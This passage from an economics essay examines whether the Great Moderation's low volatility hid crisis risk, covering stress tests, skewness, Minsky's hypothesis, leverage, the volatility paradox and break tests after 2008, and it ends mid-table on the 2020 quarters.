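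Banks and their regulators had more at stake than forecasters, and their data often covered an even shorter period. Haldane called the years from 1998 to 2007 the "Golden Decade". The standard deviation of annual growth in Britain was 0.6 percentage points in that decade, compared with 2.7 since 1857. Unemployment was about five times as variable over the long run as in the Golden Decade, inflation seven times and earnings growth twelve times.

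British regulators required banks to simulate a once-in-25-years recession. In 2007, the worst growth figure of the previous 25 years was −1.4 percent, while the average once-in-25-years figure over the full record was −3.8 percent. A bank could therefore have followed the rule and still tested itself against a recession less than half as deep as history suggested. The 25 years before 2007 did not include the worst of the early 1980s recession, so the rule became easier to satisfy as the calm continued.

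Haldane also estimated how this would have affected the price of insurance against a fall in British share prices. He considered a firm that sold such insurance in mid-2007 and based its premium on how shares had behaved in the Golden Decade. Judged by the long-run record, the firm would have charged about 45 percent too little for insurance that paid out on any fall from the current level, and nearly 90 percent too little for insurance that paid out only if prices fell by more than half. The error was largest for the rarest events, even though the standard deviation of share prices was the same in both periods.

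Bad calibration was only part of his explanation. Before the crisis, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, then the regulator, asked a group of bankers why their stress tests were so modest. One replied that nobody had an incentive to run severe ones, because in a shock that large the staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs anyway, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank. If the banker was right, better data would not have helped much, because some banks did not want realistic results.

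### The shape of the distribution

The argument so far shows only that the calm years provided little evidence about the risk of disasters. Economists have also tried to measure that risk directly, and some of their findings suggest that it did not shrink along with ordinary fluctuations.

*Vulnerable Growth* (Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, 2019) used quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile of future growth rather than its average. It related growth over the next quarter and the next year to current growth and to an index of financial conditions that combines 105 measures of lending, debt and share markets. When financial conditions tightened, the fifth percentile of future growth dropped sharply, while the 95th percentile hardly moved. Current growth helped to predict the median but not the tails. The risk of very low growth over the next year therefore depended on financial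 conditions, which steady growth figures do not measure.

This risk was partly visible in advance. In their working-paper version, Adrian and colleagues re-estimated the percentiles for each quarter from 1993 using only data from earlier quarters, though with revisions made later. The results were almost the same as with the full data, even before the crisis entered the sample. But the warning came late. In the second quarter of 2006, about a year and a half before the recession, adding financial conditions made the outlook appear safer than it did based on growth alone.

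One of their findings supports the third premise. By their measure, downside risk declined during the calm years before 2008, and they attribute the fall in volatility to that decline. But their measure centres on the fifth percentile, and a quarter that bad occurs about once every five years, so it is a good guide to ordinary recessions and a much poorer one to events that happen once every 40 years or less often. Their estimates of downside risk also changed quickly, so a low estimate offered little assurance beyond the next few quarters.

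Skewness, another way to describe the shape of a distribution, is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. A negative value means that large deviations are mostly downward. Jensen, Petrella and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage and Deepening Business-Cycle Skewness*, argue that booms became smoother and longer while busts did not. In their 2017 working paper, Jensen and colleagues compared the periods before and after 1984. The standard deviation of annual growth fell from 3.07 to 1.75 percentage points. A test could not reject a normal distribution for quarterly growth before 1984 but firmly rejected one afterwards. Swings above and below the mean were about equal in size before 1984, but afterwards the typical downward swing was more than 35 percent larger than the upward one.

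Skewness can become more negative only because the standard deviation in its denominator gets smaller. Jensen and colleagues checked for this by looking at the numerator, the average cubed deviation, on its own. It went from −2.8 before 1984 to −6.9 after, so the lopsidedness grew in absolute terms while the overall swings shrank. Dividing by the cubed standard deviation for each period gives a skewness of about −0.1 before 1984 and −1.3 after. They attribute the change to households and firms carrying more debt, which forces them to cut spending more when their collateral loses value.

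The later period that Jensen and colleagues studied includes the Great Recession. On the official figures, the skewness of quarterly growth from 1984 to 2007 was about −0.27, which chance could easily produce in 96 quarters from a symmetrical distribution. Extending the data to the end of 2016 takes the skewness to about −1.0, and the last quarter of 2008 accounts for more than 75% of that. They found a similar pattern in the other large rich economies, but these are not independent cases because the same crisis hit them all at the same time. The evidence for a more lopsided economy is good in hindsight, but a forecaster at the end of 2007 could not have detected it in the growth figures.

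Bekaert, Engstrom and Ermolov (2024), in *Uncertainty and the Economy*, divide economic shocks into an ordinary, normally distributed part and a "bad" part that is skewed towards large falls. They trace the Great Moderation to smaller supply shocks and a smaller ordinary part of demand shocks. The bad part of demand shocks played a larger role, which made growth and inflation more negatively skewed. If this is correct, the part that shrank was the one that dominates the standard deviation in normal times, so someone watching only the standard deviation would have thought that every kind of risk had fallen.

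### What lower variance did deliver

Lower variance did make ordinary recessions rarer, and a normal curve describes this part of the record well. Fitted to each period, the curve implies about 25 quarters of falling output before 1984 and 6 from 1984 to 2007. The actual counts were 21 and 4. The fit is good because zero growth is only about one to one and a half standard deviations below the mean, where there are plenty of data.

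Blanchard and Simon's forecast of longer expansions depended on this part of the curve, and it was reasonable. It was also useful to a household deciding how much to save against an ordinary spell of unemployment, or a firm deciding whether to build a factory. Fewer recessions mean fewer people losing their jobs, whatever happens to the risk of a depression. Someone who had dismissed the Great Moderation in 1990 because it did not rule out a crisis would have been too pessimistic about the next 17 years.

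It is less certain that lower variance made recessions milder. The recessions of 1990–91 and 2001 were short, but Jensen and colleagues found that output fell at a speed similar to that in earlier recessions. When they divided the speed of each fall by how variable growth was around that time, the result was on average more than twice as large for the three recessions after 1984, including the Great Recession, as for those before.

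There had also been mild recessions before the calm. By the official figures, output fell about 1.3 percent in 1960–61 and 0.6 percent in 1969–70, but about 3 percent in the next recession, from 1973 to 1975. During the calm, it fell about 1.4 percent in the recession of 1990–91 and hardly at all in that of 2001.

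## How calm can build up the risk of a crisis

The calculation from 96 quiet quarters and the fourth premise both assume that the crisis rate stays the same however long the calm lasts. That assumption is wrong if quiet years lead people to borrow more and keep less in reserve, because the crisis rate then rises while the track record improves. Economists use the term "endogenous risk" for risk that comes from how people respond to conditions.

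### Minsky's sequence

The American economist Hyman Minsky gave the best-known version of this argument. Minsky (1992), in *The Financial Instability Hypothesis*, sorted borrowers by whether their income covers what they owe:

- A hedge borrower can pay both the interest and the principal out of income.
- A speculative borrower can pay the interest but not the principal, and needs a new loan whenever an old one falls due.
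- A Ponzi borrower can't even pay the interest, and has to borrow more or sell assets to meet it.

Minsky argued that an economy may well settle down after a disturbance if most of its borrowers are hedge borrowers. The more speculative and Ponzi borrowers it has, the more likely it is to amplify the disturbance. His main claim was that long prosperity moves an economy from hedge borrowing towards the other two kinds.

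In good years, nearly everyone can meet their payments, so lenders and borrowers come to see less risk and agree on larger loans with thinner safety margins. Banks encourage this because they make money by lending. Minsky called bankers "merchants of debt" who keep devising new kinds of loan. Eventually many borrowers depend on refinancing. A modest setback then leaves some of them short of cash, and when they sell assets to raise it, they lower the value of other people's assets.

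The setback Minsky described was a central bank raising interest rates to fight inflation. A firm that earns $10 million a year and owes $100 million at 8 percent can pay its $8 million of interest, but it has to refinance the debt. If the rate on its new loans is 12 percent, it owes $12 million a year in interest and becomes a Ponzi borrower, even though its earnings haven't fallen.

Each step is plausible, but Minsky called the drift towards fragile borrowing a "theorem" without proving it in the paper or saying how long the drift takes. Most crises follow some prosperous years, so a claim with no time scale is hard to refute. He also thought large government deficits, which support profits in a slump, had made economies much less vulnerable to a collapse like that of 1929–33.

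### How a quiet market raises leverage

Lower measured risk can lead to more borrowing even if nobody becomes more optimistic. Many banks limit their positions by value at risk, the loss they expect to exceed only rarely, say one time in a hundred. On a normal curve that loss is 2.33 standard deviations. A bank that holds just enough of its own money (its equity) to cover it can have leverage, the ratio of assets to equity, of

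1/(2.33 · σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the percentage change in the value of its assets. If σ is 4.3 percent, the limit is about 10. If σ falls to 1.7 percent, the limit rises to about 25, and the bank has followed the same rule throughout. Tobias Adrian and Hyun Song Shin have argued that risk management of this kind is why financial firms' leverage tends to rise in booms.

A small balance sheet shows what the extra leverage does when asset prices fall by 5 percent:

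| | Leverage of 10 | Leverage of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Assets before the fall | 100 | 100 |
| Debt | 90 | 96 |
| Equity before the fall | 10 | 4 |
| Assets after the fall | 95 | 95 |
| Equity after the fall | 5 | −1 |

The bank with leverage of 10 loses half its equity, and the bank with leverage of 25 can no longer repay its debts.

Losses spread when banks sell assets to reduce their leverage. The first bank now has 95 of assets and 5 of equity, which is leverage of 19. To get back to 10, it has to sell 45 of assets. To keep its leverage at L, a bank has to sell about (L − 1) percent of its assets for every 1 percent that prices fall. Suppose that selling a tenth of what the banks still hold lowers the price by half a percent. If all the banks have leverage of 10, each round of selling causes a further fall 0.45 times as large as the one before, and an initial fall of 1 percent grows to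 about 1.8 percent in total. If they have leverage of 25, each fall is 1.2 times as large as the one before, and the selling stops only when an outside buyer steps in.

### The volatility paradox

In this example, leverage is given. *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector*, by the Princeton economists Brunnermeier and Sannikov (2014), presents a model in which people choose their own leverage, knowing that crises can happen.

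In the model, both experts and households can own capital, but experts get more output from it. The experts stand for banks and the firms they finance. In the basic version, they can raise money only by issuing safe debt to households, so all the gains and losses on their capital fall on their own net worth. They are also less patient than households, and once they think their net worth is large enough, they pay out further profits.

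Two kinds of risk affect the value of an expert's capital. Exogenous risk consists of random changes in the productivity of capital, and the researcher sets its size, σ. Endogenous risk consists of swings in the price of capital that arise when experts have to adjust their holdings.

In normal times, experts absorb a moderate loss by paying themselves less. They do not need to sell capital, so its price hardly moves. After a run of losses, they have already stopped paying themselves and can reduce their risk only by selling capital to households, who will pay less for it. The lower price reduces the net worth of all the other experts, so they sell too. Even small shocks then have large effects, and recovery is slow because experts need time to rebuild their net worth.

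Brunnermeier and Sannikov solved the model for several sizes of exogenous risk:

| Exogenous risk, σ (%) | Largest endogenous risk (%) | Share of time in crisis (%) | Expected time from normal conditions to a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.64 | 14.2 | 24.2 |
| 5 | 6.69 | 6.8 | 31.8 |
| 1 | 6.51 | 3.4 | 26.4 |
| 0.2 | 6.36 | 3.1 | 9.4 |
| 0.1 | 6.33 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The last column is in the model's units of time, and "crisis" means any time when households hold some of the capital. Exogenous risk is a hundred times smaller in the bottom row than in the top one, yet peak endogenous risk is almost the same. When shocks are small, experts pay out more and keep a thinner cushion, so a smaller loss pushes them into selling. Brunnermeier and Sannikov named this the volatility paradox.

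Even in calm periods, the experts know how large the shocks are and expect crises from time to time. But each takes the market price as given and has no reason to consider how their own forced sales will hurt the others. If real crises build up this way, better information about risk would not prevent them.

The table gives less support to the idea that calm causes crises than the name of the paradox suggests. Halving σ from 10 to 5 percent also halves the share of time in crisis and lengthens the expected wait for a crisis by about a third. The wait becomes shorter than it was at 10 percent only when σ is much lower. Growth in the United States became about half as volatile after 1984. That calm would have made crises rarer but no less violent if the economy was near the top of the table, and would have brought them sooner if it was near the bottom. The growth figures cannot show which row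 applies, because the model's σ measures shocks to the value of capital and not to GDP. A model of this kind can show little more than consistency with events, and Brunnermeier and Sannikov described their result as "consistent with" the calm before the crisis.

"A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector" (Brunnermeier and Sannikov, 2014) finds that the worst swings depend much less on the size of outside shocks than on how far prices could fall in a forced sale, which depends on what capital is worth to households. In the model, experts borrow from households to invest. When they can insure each other against individual losses, as mortgage securities and credit derivatives were supposed to allow, they borrow more and the system becomes less stable. Making borrowing more expensive has the opposite effect.

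### Low volatility and later banking crises

Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) tested the idea that calm can build up the risk of a crisis in *Learning from History*. They collected share prices for 60 countries, going back to 1800 for the United States and Britain, and matched them with a list of 259 banking crises. The combined data covered about 3,700 country-years.

"Learning from History: Volatility and Financial Crises" measures volatility for each country and year as the standard deviation of twelve monthly changes in share prices, adjusted for inflation. It compares this with a slow-moving trend estimated only from earlier years, so that the measure uses only information available at the time. A country counts as unusually calm if its volatility is below its own trend. The paper then estimates how the probability that a banking crisis begins in a given year depends on how far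 volatility was below trend, on average, over the previous five years, controlling for income, inflation, public debt and the quality of political institutions.

With these other factors accounted for, the level of volatility did not predict crises, but unusually low volatility did. Volatility 1 percent below trend over five years went with a 1.01 percent higher probability of a crisis. In statistical models of this kind, the 1.01 is normally in percentage points. By the study's list of crises, a typical OECD country has a banking crisis every 37 years, a probability of about 2.7 percent a year. If the 1.01 is in percentage points, volatility 1 percent below trend would raise that probability to about 3.7 percent, which is a large effect.

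Danielsson and colleagues found a smaller effect when they measured calm over one year (0.64) or two (0.68), and the effect had weakened again at ten years (0.84). They suggest that people need a few years of calm before they change their behaviour, and that after many years unusually low volatility comes to seem normal.

Low volatility was also a fairly good warning signal. Given one country-year in which a crisis began and another in which none did, a model that used only low volatility gave the crisis year the higher estimated risk about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor had earlier reached 72 percent with credit growth. On their data, a model using both measures reached 85 percent.

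Danielsson and colleagues could check the steps between calm and crisis only for recent decades. In 37 countries since the 1960s, lending relative to GDP rose further above its trend after periods of low volatility. In 31 countries since the 1980s, the leverage of financial firms did the same, even after allowing for total credit. These are the steps Minsky described. The link between low volatility and crises also remained when they left out the main crisis periods, including the Great Depression and 2007–10, so it doesn't depend on the latter, which led people to look for it.

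Some of their results, however, limit how far this applies to the Great Moderation. They found no link between volatility and crises from 1800 to 1913, which they attribute to the small role of stock markets at the time. They also found none in 24 OECD countries from 1967 to 2006, the rich countries and decades that matter most here. They attribute this to the small number of crises in that sample, and they do find the link when they follow the same countries from 1800 to 2010. Their explanation may be right, but the evidence for the link still comes mainly from other times and places.

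Another difficulty is that Danielsson and colleagues studied calm in share prices, not in output and inflation. Of the periods they compared, 1985–2006 had the highest average stock market volatility, and those are almost exactly the years of the Great Moderation. Share prices in some countries did go through quiet spells, and they point to the low volatility in the United States in the years before 2008. Their results therefore fit the idea that a few quiet years in the markets encouraged risk-taking just before the crisis, but they provide little evidence on whether twenty years of steady growth did.

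### Credit and the shape of the business cycle

In *Macrofinancial History and the New Business Cycle Facts*, Jordà, Schularick and Alan Taylor (2016) studied the long history of lending and business cycles in rich countries. They found that the ratio of credit to GDP was nearly stable for about a century, then rose steeply over the following forty years. Economies with more credit relative to GDP had somewhat steadier growth but more tail risk. This agrees with the more lopsided cycles that Jensen and colleagues blamed on household and company debt.

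In Minsky's sequence, calm leads to borrowing and borrowing leads to a crisis. The pattern also allows a different explanation, in which growing credit may both smooth ordinary fluctuations and make the rare collapses worse. Calm would then be a side effect of the debt, not its cause. The fourth premise could be literally true, since calm itself would do no harm, but the inference to safety would still fail because whatever made the economy steadier also made it more fragile. Given how gradually financial markets developed, credit probably did not cause most of the fall in volatility after 1984, but it could still have made the crisis worse.

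### Rival accounts of 2008

Charles Bean, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in his lecture *The Great Moderation, the Great Panic and the Great Contraction* (2009) that the Great Moderation was partly to blame for the crisis because it had encouraged people to be too optimistic about risk. He thought this optimism, combined with low interest rates, which he attributed to loose monetary policy and high saving in Asia, led banks to build up too much leverage. He also blamed distorted incentives in the financial industry, which led firms to misprice risks and let them build up in a few places. When more borrowers defaulted than expected, lenders could not tell who would bear the losses, and the markets in which banks raise money shut down.

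Bean's account differs from the volatility paradox because his bankers misjudged the risk, while the experts in the model judge it correctly. It is also a narrative that gives many causes without estimating how much each contributed. Even without the calm, low interest rates and bad incentives might have been enough to cause the crisis.

John Taylor put most of the blame on low interest rates. The Federal Reserve lowered the federal funds rate to 1 percent in mid-2003 and kept it there for a year. Taylor's formula for setting the rate gives 3 percent when inflation is 2 percent and output is 2 percent below trend. He argued that the formula gave a considerably higher rate than the Fed's in these years, and that a higher rate would have prevented much of the housing boom.

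Bernanke, by then chairman of the Federal Reserve, replied in a speech in January 2010. When he put policymakers' inflation forecasts from the time into the formula, instead of the inflation already measured, it gave rates much closer to the ones they had set. He also compared rich countries and found that differences in monetary policy explained very little of the differences in how fast house prices had risen. He thought the main failing was lax mortgage lending, and that stricter regulation would have been a better remedy than higher interest rates.

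Bernanke's point about forecasts explains why officials chose a low rate, but it does not show that the rate was right for the economy. In Orphanides's account of the 1970s, officials likewise responded sensibly to mistaken figures. The comparison between countries is stronger evidence, though Bernanke was defending decisions he had helped make. If Taylor was right, the second premise failed first, because the good policy meant to keep the economy steady had lapsed. Calm might have contributed by making the lapse seem harmless, but Taylor's argument does not depend on this.

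Failures of regulation are the third main explanation. In 2011, a majority of the commission set up by the United States Congress to investigate the crisis concluded that it had been avoidable and that regulation and supervision had failed on a wide scale. This explanation is hard to separate from one based on calm, and the crisis may have required both weak rules and quiet years. The British rule on stress tests, for example, became easier to satisfy as the bad years dropped out of the record. In the working-paper version of their study, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2016) also reported that volatility had a stronger effect on crises where financial markets were more prominent and less regulated.

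In *Disentangling the Channels of the 2007–2009 Recession* (2012), Stock and Watson summarised 200 economic series in a small number of common factors to examine whether the economy had behaved in a new way. They concluded that the shocks were larger versions of ones the economy had experienced before, mostly associated with financial disruption and uncertainty, and that the economy responded to them much as it had in the past.

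This fits their earlier view that smaller shocks had produced most of the calm, and it counts against the idea that high debt had changed how the economy reacts to a given shock. It does not count against Minsky's argument, because if banks with leverage of 25 sell assets in a panic, the sale appears in the model as a large financial shock, whatever led the banks to choose that leverage. The model can therefore make a build-up of debt look like bad luck, just as it could make better policy before 2007 look like good luck.

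### Telling cause from sequence

One crisis after one long calm cannot settle whether calm causes crises, but comparing countries could. If it does, countries that become calmer should have more crises than similar countries that don't. Canada's growth also became steadier, yet none of its banks failed in 2008, so calm was evidently not enough by itself. It could still make a crisis more likely where regulation or lending standards are weak.

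A more informative comparison would be between banks that went through the same events but measured risk differently. Suppose two banks in the same country face the same interest rates and supervisor, but one calculates value at risk from the last five years of data and the other from the last thirty. If calm leads banks to raise their leverage, the bank with the short record should have higher leverage after five quiet years. If the cause is low interest rates or weak supervision, both banks should have increased their leverage by about the same amount. Banks that choose a short record may also take more risk in other ways, so the best test would be a rule change that forced some banks to switch.

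Danielsson and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of calm from that of low interest rates. In one check, using data from 37 countries since the 1960s, they controlled for real interest rates and for how far credit was above its trend, and low volatility still predicted crises. This makes it less likely that low interest rates explain the whole pattern. The result is slightly puzzling for Minsky's account, though, because if calm leads to crises through lending, controlling for lending should remove much of the effect. Leverage inside banks, which this check left out, may account for the rest.

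A long quiet period can be almost equally likely whether or not calm raises the risk of a crisis. At a constant rate of one crisis every 40 years, the chance of 24 quiet years is about 55 percent. If the yearly chance of a crisis instead starts at 1.25 percent, half the constant rate, and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further year of calm, the chance of 24 quiet years is about 56 percent. The record from 1984 to 2007 therefore gives no reason to prefer either assumption. But the chance of a crisis in the following ten years is 22 percent under the constant rate and 34 percent under the rising one.

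## Whether the Great Moderation ended in 2008

The recession ended in June 2009. Seven months later, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Does the Great Recession really mean the end of the Great Moderation?*, argued that the Great Moderation had survived it, and that people would remember the crisis as "a violent storm in otherwise temperate times". Within three weeks, Crooked Timber's *Zombie ideas walk again* (2010) answered that unemployment was above 10 percent and foreclosures were on a massive scale, so the idea of a Great Moderation should be "buried once and for all".

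The two articles disagree less than they appear to. Coibion and Gorodnichenko were writing about volatility over several years, and Crooked Timber about how much harm one recession had done. Both are right if an economy has a disastrous year and then becomes steady again. In 2010 it was still unclear whether growth would do so.

### Evidence for an end

Todd Clark, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, made one of the first careful measurements in *Is the Great Moderation Over?* (2009). He used a model of growth in which the coefficients and the size of the shocks could change from quarter to quarter. For each quarter, he calculated the long-run standard deviation of growth if the coefficients and shock sizes stayed at that quarter's values. At annual rates, it fell from 5.4 percentage points in 1980 to 2.1 in 1986, but was back up to 3.5 by the second quarter of 2009,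 undoing about two fifths of the earlier fall. He estimated a 96 percent probability that volatility was higher than at the end of 2003, and found similar increases in the other six large industrial economies.

Every American series Clark examined became less volatile in the 1980s. The later rise in volatility was less widespread. In 2009 volatility was clearly up for goods, investment, employment, and inflation including food and energy, but much less so for services, inventories, ten-year bond yields, and inflation excluding food and energy.

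Keating and Valcarcel (2012), in *What's So Great about the Great Moderation?*, used at least 140 years of data for each of eight countries. Volatility rose with the First World War, stayed fairly high until the end of the Second, and then dropped quickly until the mid to late 1960s. This postwar drop was larger than the drop during the Great Moderation in all eight countries. They concluded that the financial crisis had reversed the Great Moderation's drop in nearly all of the countries, and had also partly reversed the postwar drop in some.

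Both studies let volatility drift, so their estimates respond quickly to a crisis but give little idea of how long its effects will last. After two terrible quarters, estimated volatility will be high whether or not the economy has changed. The abstract of the journal version of Keating and Valcarcel's paper (2017) no longer included the claim about the crisis. It said that volatility had been lowest during or shortly after the Great Moderation.

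According to Gadea-Rivas and colleagues, Ng and Wright also thought the stability was gone, in *Facts and Challenges from the Great Recession for Forecasting and Macroeconomic Modeling* (2013), because recent recessions had begun in financial markets. Recoveries from such recessions are slow, especially in lending and employment. But Ng and Wright also trace the two mild recessions of the calm years to financial causes, the savings-and-loan crisis and the internet bubble, so a financial origin alone did not end the calm.

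### A temporary rise or a new regime

Coibion and Gorodnichenko measured volatility as the standard deviation of growth over a moving five-year window. Volatility had roughly halved between the late 1970s and the 1990s, and every recession since then had raised it temporarily. The Great Recession raised it the most, but it stayed well below its 1970s levels.

A moving window can mislead, because the last quarter of 2008 counts fully for five years and then drops out all at once. They therefore also used weights that shrink by 10 percent for each quarter further back, and on that measure volatility had already passed its peak. They also extended the series with professional forecasts and found that even the most pessimistic ones implied volatility far below that of the 1970s. This last step is weak because a forecast is an average of the outcomes that a forecaster thinks possible. Forecasts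 are therefore nearly always smoother than the growth that follows, and a series extended with them will look calm almost regardless of what happens.

Clark reached a similar conclusion by elimination. Inventories had not become more volatile, the old ceilings on deposit interest rates had not returned, and most observers thought the Federal Reserve had behaved consistently since the early 1980s. Since the likely causes of the calm remained, he attributed the rise in volatility to larger shocks to oil prices and finance. He expected occasional shifts between high and low volatility, "with low volatility the norm".

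Jason Furman, who headed the White House Council of Economic Advisers, reexamined the role of inventories in 2014, as Conversable Economist reported. Before the crisis, a change in how inventories moved with sales had accounted for nearly half of the decline in the variance of durable goods output. In data that included the Great Recession, inventories and sales again tended to move together, as they had before 1984, and this made the recession worse. Furman cautioned that he had only a few years of data. Consumption, however, had stayed steadier in the short run even through the recession.

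### Why a break in 2007 is hard to detect

Gadea-Rivas and colleagues, one of whom had co-written the original break study with McConnell, reran that study's test on data up to the end of 2013. The largest statistic was 15.70, at the second quarter of 1984, and the probability of a value that large if there had been no break was 0.003. The original study had found 17.80, at the first quarter of 1984. The Great Recession therefore did little to weaken the evidence that volatility fell around 1984.

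But this test looks for only one break. The standard deviation of quarterly growth was 1.12 percentage points before 1984, 0.50 from 1984 through 2007, and 0.80 from 2008 to 2013, a period that includes the recession and the recovery. For 1984 to 2013 as a whole, it was about 0.6, far below 1.12, so the test would find the 1984 break whether or not volatility had risen again in 2008.

The test also needs enough quarters on each side of a break, so it does not consider break dates in the first or last 15 percent of the sample. With data up to the end of 2013, that excludes every date after about the end of 2004, including late 2007. Gadea-Rivas and colleagues excluded only 10 percent at each end when they tested for several breaks in average growth, which moves the last possible date to about the end of 2007.

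Even when a date qualifies, 24 quarters is a small sample for estimating a standard deviation, particularly when one quarter is extreme. In the official figures, the last quarter of 2008 alone accounts for at least 30 percent of the variance from 2008 to 2013.

To allow for several breaks, Gadea-Rivas and colleagues used a test based on cumulative sums of squares. Let C(k) be the sum of the squared movements in growth up to quarter k, and T the total number of quarters. The test looks at

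D(k) = C(k)/C(T) − k/T

If volatility never changes, the squared movements accumulate at a steady rate and D(k) stays near zero. By early 1984, about 51 percent of the quarters had passed, but the standard deviations above imply that about 80 percent of the squared movement had occurred. D was therefore about 0.29, which indicates a large fall in volatility.

The same calculation can then start in 1984. By the end of 2007, 80 percent of these later quarters had passed, but only about 61 percent of the squared movement had occurred, so D was about −0.19. The simplest version of the test multiplies the absolute value of D by √(T/2), which gives about 1.5. This exceeds the 5 percent threshold of about 1.36, so this version would indicate that volatility rose again.

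However, that threshold assumes normally distributed shocks, and GDP growth has much fatter tails, so a single extreme quarter can produce a false break. Correcting for these fat tails lowers the statistic to about 0.9. Gadea-Rivas and colleagues used corrected versions and found one break, in 1984, and none near 2008. A second method for finding several breaks gave the same answer. The correction is sound, but the result depends on treating the end of 2008 as a rare event within a steady process rather than the start of a new one. With so few quarters, the data could not show which it was.

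### Making the Great Recession longer

To see what would overturn their result, the three economists first checked whether the tests were missing a break because the recession came at the end of the data. They inserted the quarters from 2008 to 2013 at every possible point in the calm years. In 93 percent of cases, the tests still found only the 1984 break. The exceptions came when they inserted the quarters near the start of the calm, which made the break appear later.

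Next, they added 5, 10 or 15 years of artificial data after 2013. They built each extension by drawing blocks of consecutive quarters at random from a chosen period, with an average length of 16 quarters, and repeated this 10,000 times. In one version the quarters came from 2008–2013, as if the recession and its weak recovery kept recurring. In another, they came from before 1984. They also tried quarters from 2008–2013 with the swings enlarged to match the volatility before 1984, and quarters in which a fast recovery of the old kind followed every recession. One of their two methods gave the following results:

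| Quarters added after 2013 | Only the 1984 break found, 5 years added (%) | 10 years added (%) | 15 years added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like 2008–2013 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Like 2008–2013, with pre-1984 volatility | 97 | 92 | 78 |
| Like 2008–2013, with fast recoveries | – | – | 49 |
| Like 2008–2013, with both changes | – | – | 10 |
| Like the years before 1984 | 68 | 24 | 6 |

Gadea-Rivas and colleagues concluded that it would take six to eight years of turbulence like that before 1984 to overturn the Great Moderation. Detecting the calm took about as long. By an earlier estimate that they cite, the 1984 break did not show up clearly in the data until 1991 or 1992.

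They found these results compelling, but the first two rows show how much the tests can miss. The quarters from 2008 to 2013 have a standard deviation of 0.80, which is 60 percent higher than in the calm years. When volatility stayed near that level for 15 more years, the method never reported a change. In the second row, growth is as volatile as it was before 1984, so the Great Moderation, if it means low volatility, would clearly be over. Yet after 15 years the method still found no end to the calm in 78 percent of cases. The tests detect steady turbulence well but often miss the change when a deep recession interrupts the calm every few years.

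With 15 years of pre-1984 data added, one method found no break at all in 41 percent of cases and the other in 69 percent, because the new turbulence would have made the calm look like a temporary lull. So the absence of a second break is good evidence that the economy of 2008–2013 did not behave like that of the 1970s, but much weaker evidence that volatility returned fully to its pre-2008 level.

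### Weak recoveries and measured calm

The three economists took the third and fourth rows as a sign that the calm had more to do with expansions than with recessions. Growth during the Great Recession was statistically indistinguishable from growth in the recessions before 1984 (p = 0.61), but growth in the first year of the recovery differed (p = 0.02). Output in the first year of recovery grew by an average of 1.63 percent a quarter after the older recessions, 0.61 percent after those of 1990–91 and 2001, and 0.66 percent after the Great Recession.

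Ng and Wright's figures show the same change. Annualized growth in the first four quarters after a recession averaged about 6.1 percent from 1960 to 1983 and about 2.5 percent from 1984 to 2012. Surges above the average raise the standard deviation just as slumps below it do, so an economy that rebounds less strongly will look calmer. Gadea-Rivas and colleagues called feeble expansions "the price to pay for low volatility".

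This weakens the welfare case for the calm, but the word "price" suggests that steadiness caused the weak recoveries, which they did not establish. In SKEMA's *Does the Great Recession imply the end of the Great Moderation?*, Amélie Charles, Olivier Darné and Laurent Ferrara found no clear link between volatility and average growth in ten rich countries once they allowed for breaks in both. That is a reason for caution, though it does not rule out an effect on recoveries in particular.

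Gadea-Rivas and colleagues also inferred that the cause of the calm must be structural, since the calm had outlasted both huge shocks and what John Taylor considered a lapse in policy. Coibion and Gorodnichenko had taken its survival as support for the good-policy explanation. Neither inference is strong, because the data would look much the same if the calm came from small shocks, which resumed after a few very large ones.

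### Other countries and a longer record

Charles, Darné and Ferrara also separated permanent changes in growth and volatility from temporary ones. They concluded that the Great Recession had a dramatic but short-lived effect on growth and did not change the volatility regime in any of the ten countries. By their account, volatility had stayed low since 2011. The debate had largely reversed since 2010. Marginal Revolution's *The Great Moderation Never Ended* (2017) described the recession as an interruption of the Moderation.

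Duran (2019), in *Structural change and output volatility reduction in OECD countries*, proposed that a "Second Great Moderation" began in 2010. Duran measured how far the combined output of the OECD countries deviated from a smooth trend, up to the third quarter of 2018. The standard deviation was 1.53 percent from 1972 to 1983, 1.04 from then to early 2010, and 0.4 afterwards. Leaving out the crisis years lowers the middle figure to 0.83, so the crisis accounts for only part of the difference. The fall was statistically significant in 24 of 26 countries.

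That break may be unreliable. Duran used the simplest version of the cumulative test, without the correction for fat tails, and Gadea-Rivas and colleagues warn that this version tends to find too many breaks. The period after 2010 also starts just after a recession and ends before the next one. For the United States and many other members it is one unbroken expansion, and nearly any expansion is steadier than a period that contains recessions. The result is good evidence that volatility did not stay high after the crisis, but eight quiet years are little evidence that the economy had become calmer than in the 1990s.

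The researchers who ran the original test also examined American data going back to 1875. In a VoxEU article, they reported three breaks in variance, one around the end of each world war and one in 1984. They thought that the Great Moderation had changed the series as much as the Second World War had. They also found no sign in the long record that the calm had ended in 2008.

This gives a forecaster more than one example of a regime ending, which the postwar data could not provide. Three breaks in about 140 years is one every 47 years, or about a 19 percent chance of a break in any ten years. That is near the bottom of the 17 to 35 percent range that the evidence in 2007 supported. However, two of the three breaks came with world wars, so the rate may be a poor guide to peacetime. Economic historians also had to reconstruct quarterly output for the years before 1947, when the official series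 begins.

Keating and Valcarcel disagree about the size of the change. In their journal article, they find that the reductions in volatility during the Great Moderation in their eight countries were small compared with those after 1945 and, unlike them, not statistically significant. They had noted in their working paper that the Great Moderation often only reversed an increase in volatility from the 1970s. This fits Blanchard and Simon's view that volatility fell over a long period, with an interruption. If that view is right, the calm after 1984 was less of a new state, and whether it ended matters less than whether another decade like the 1970s can happen.

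### The quarters of 2020

Charles, Darné and Ferrara also warned that the pandemic might end the calm. American output fell at an annual rate of 28 percent in the second quarter of 2020, then grew at a rate of about 35 percent in the third. No earlier postwar quarter comes close to either figure, and a researcher's answer to whether the Great Moderation still holds now depends heavily on how they treat these two quarters.

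A simple calculation shows by how much. Take 100 quarters as steady as those from 1984 to 2007, with average growth of 3.25 percent and a standard deviation of 2.08, and add the two quarters from 2020. The estimated standard deviation then depends on the method:

| Treatment of the two quarters | Estimated standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 2.1 |
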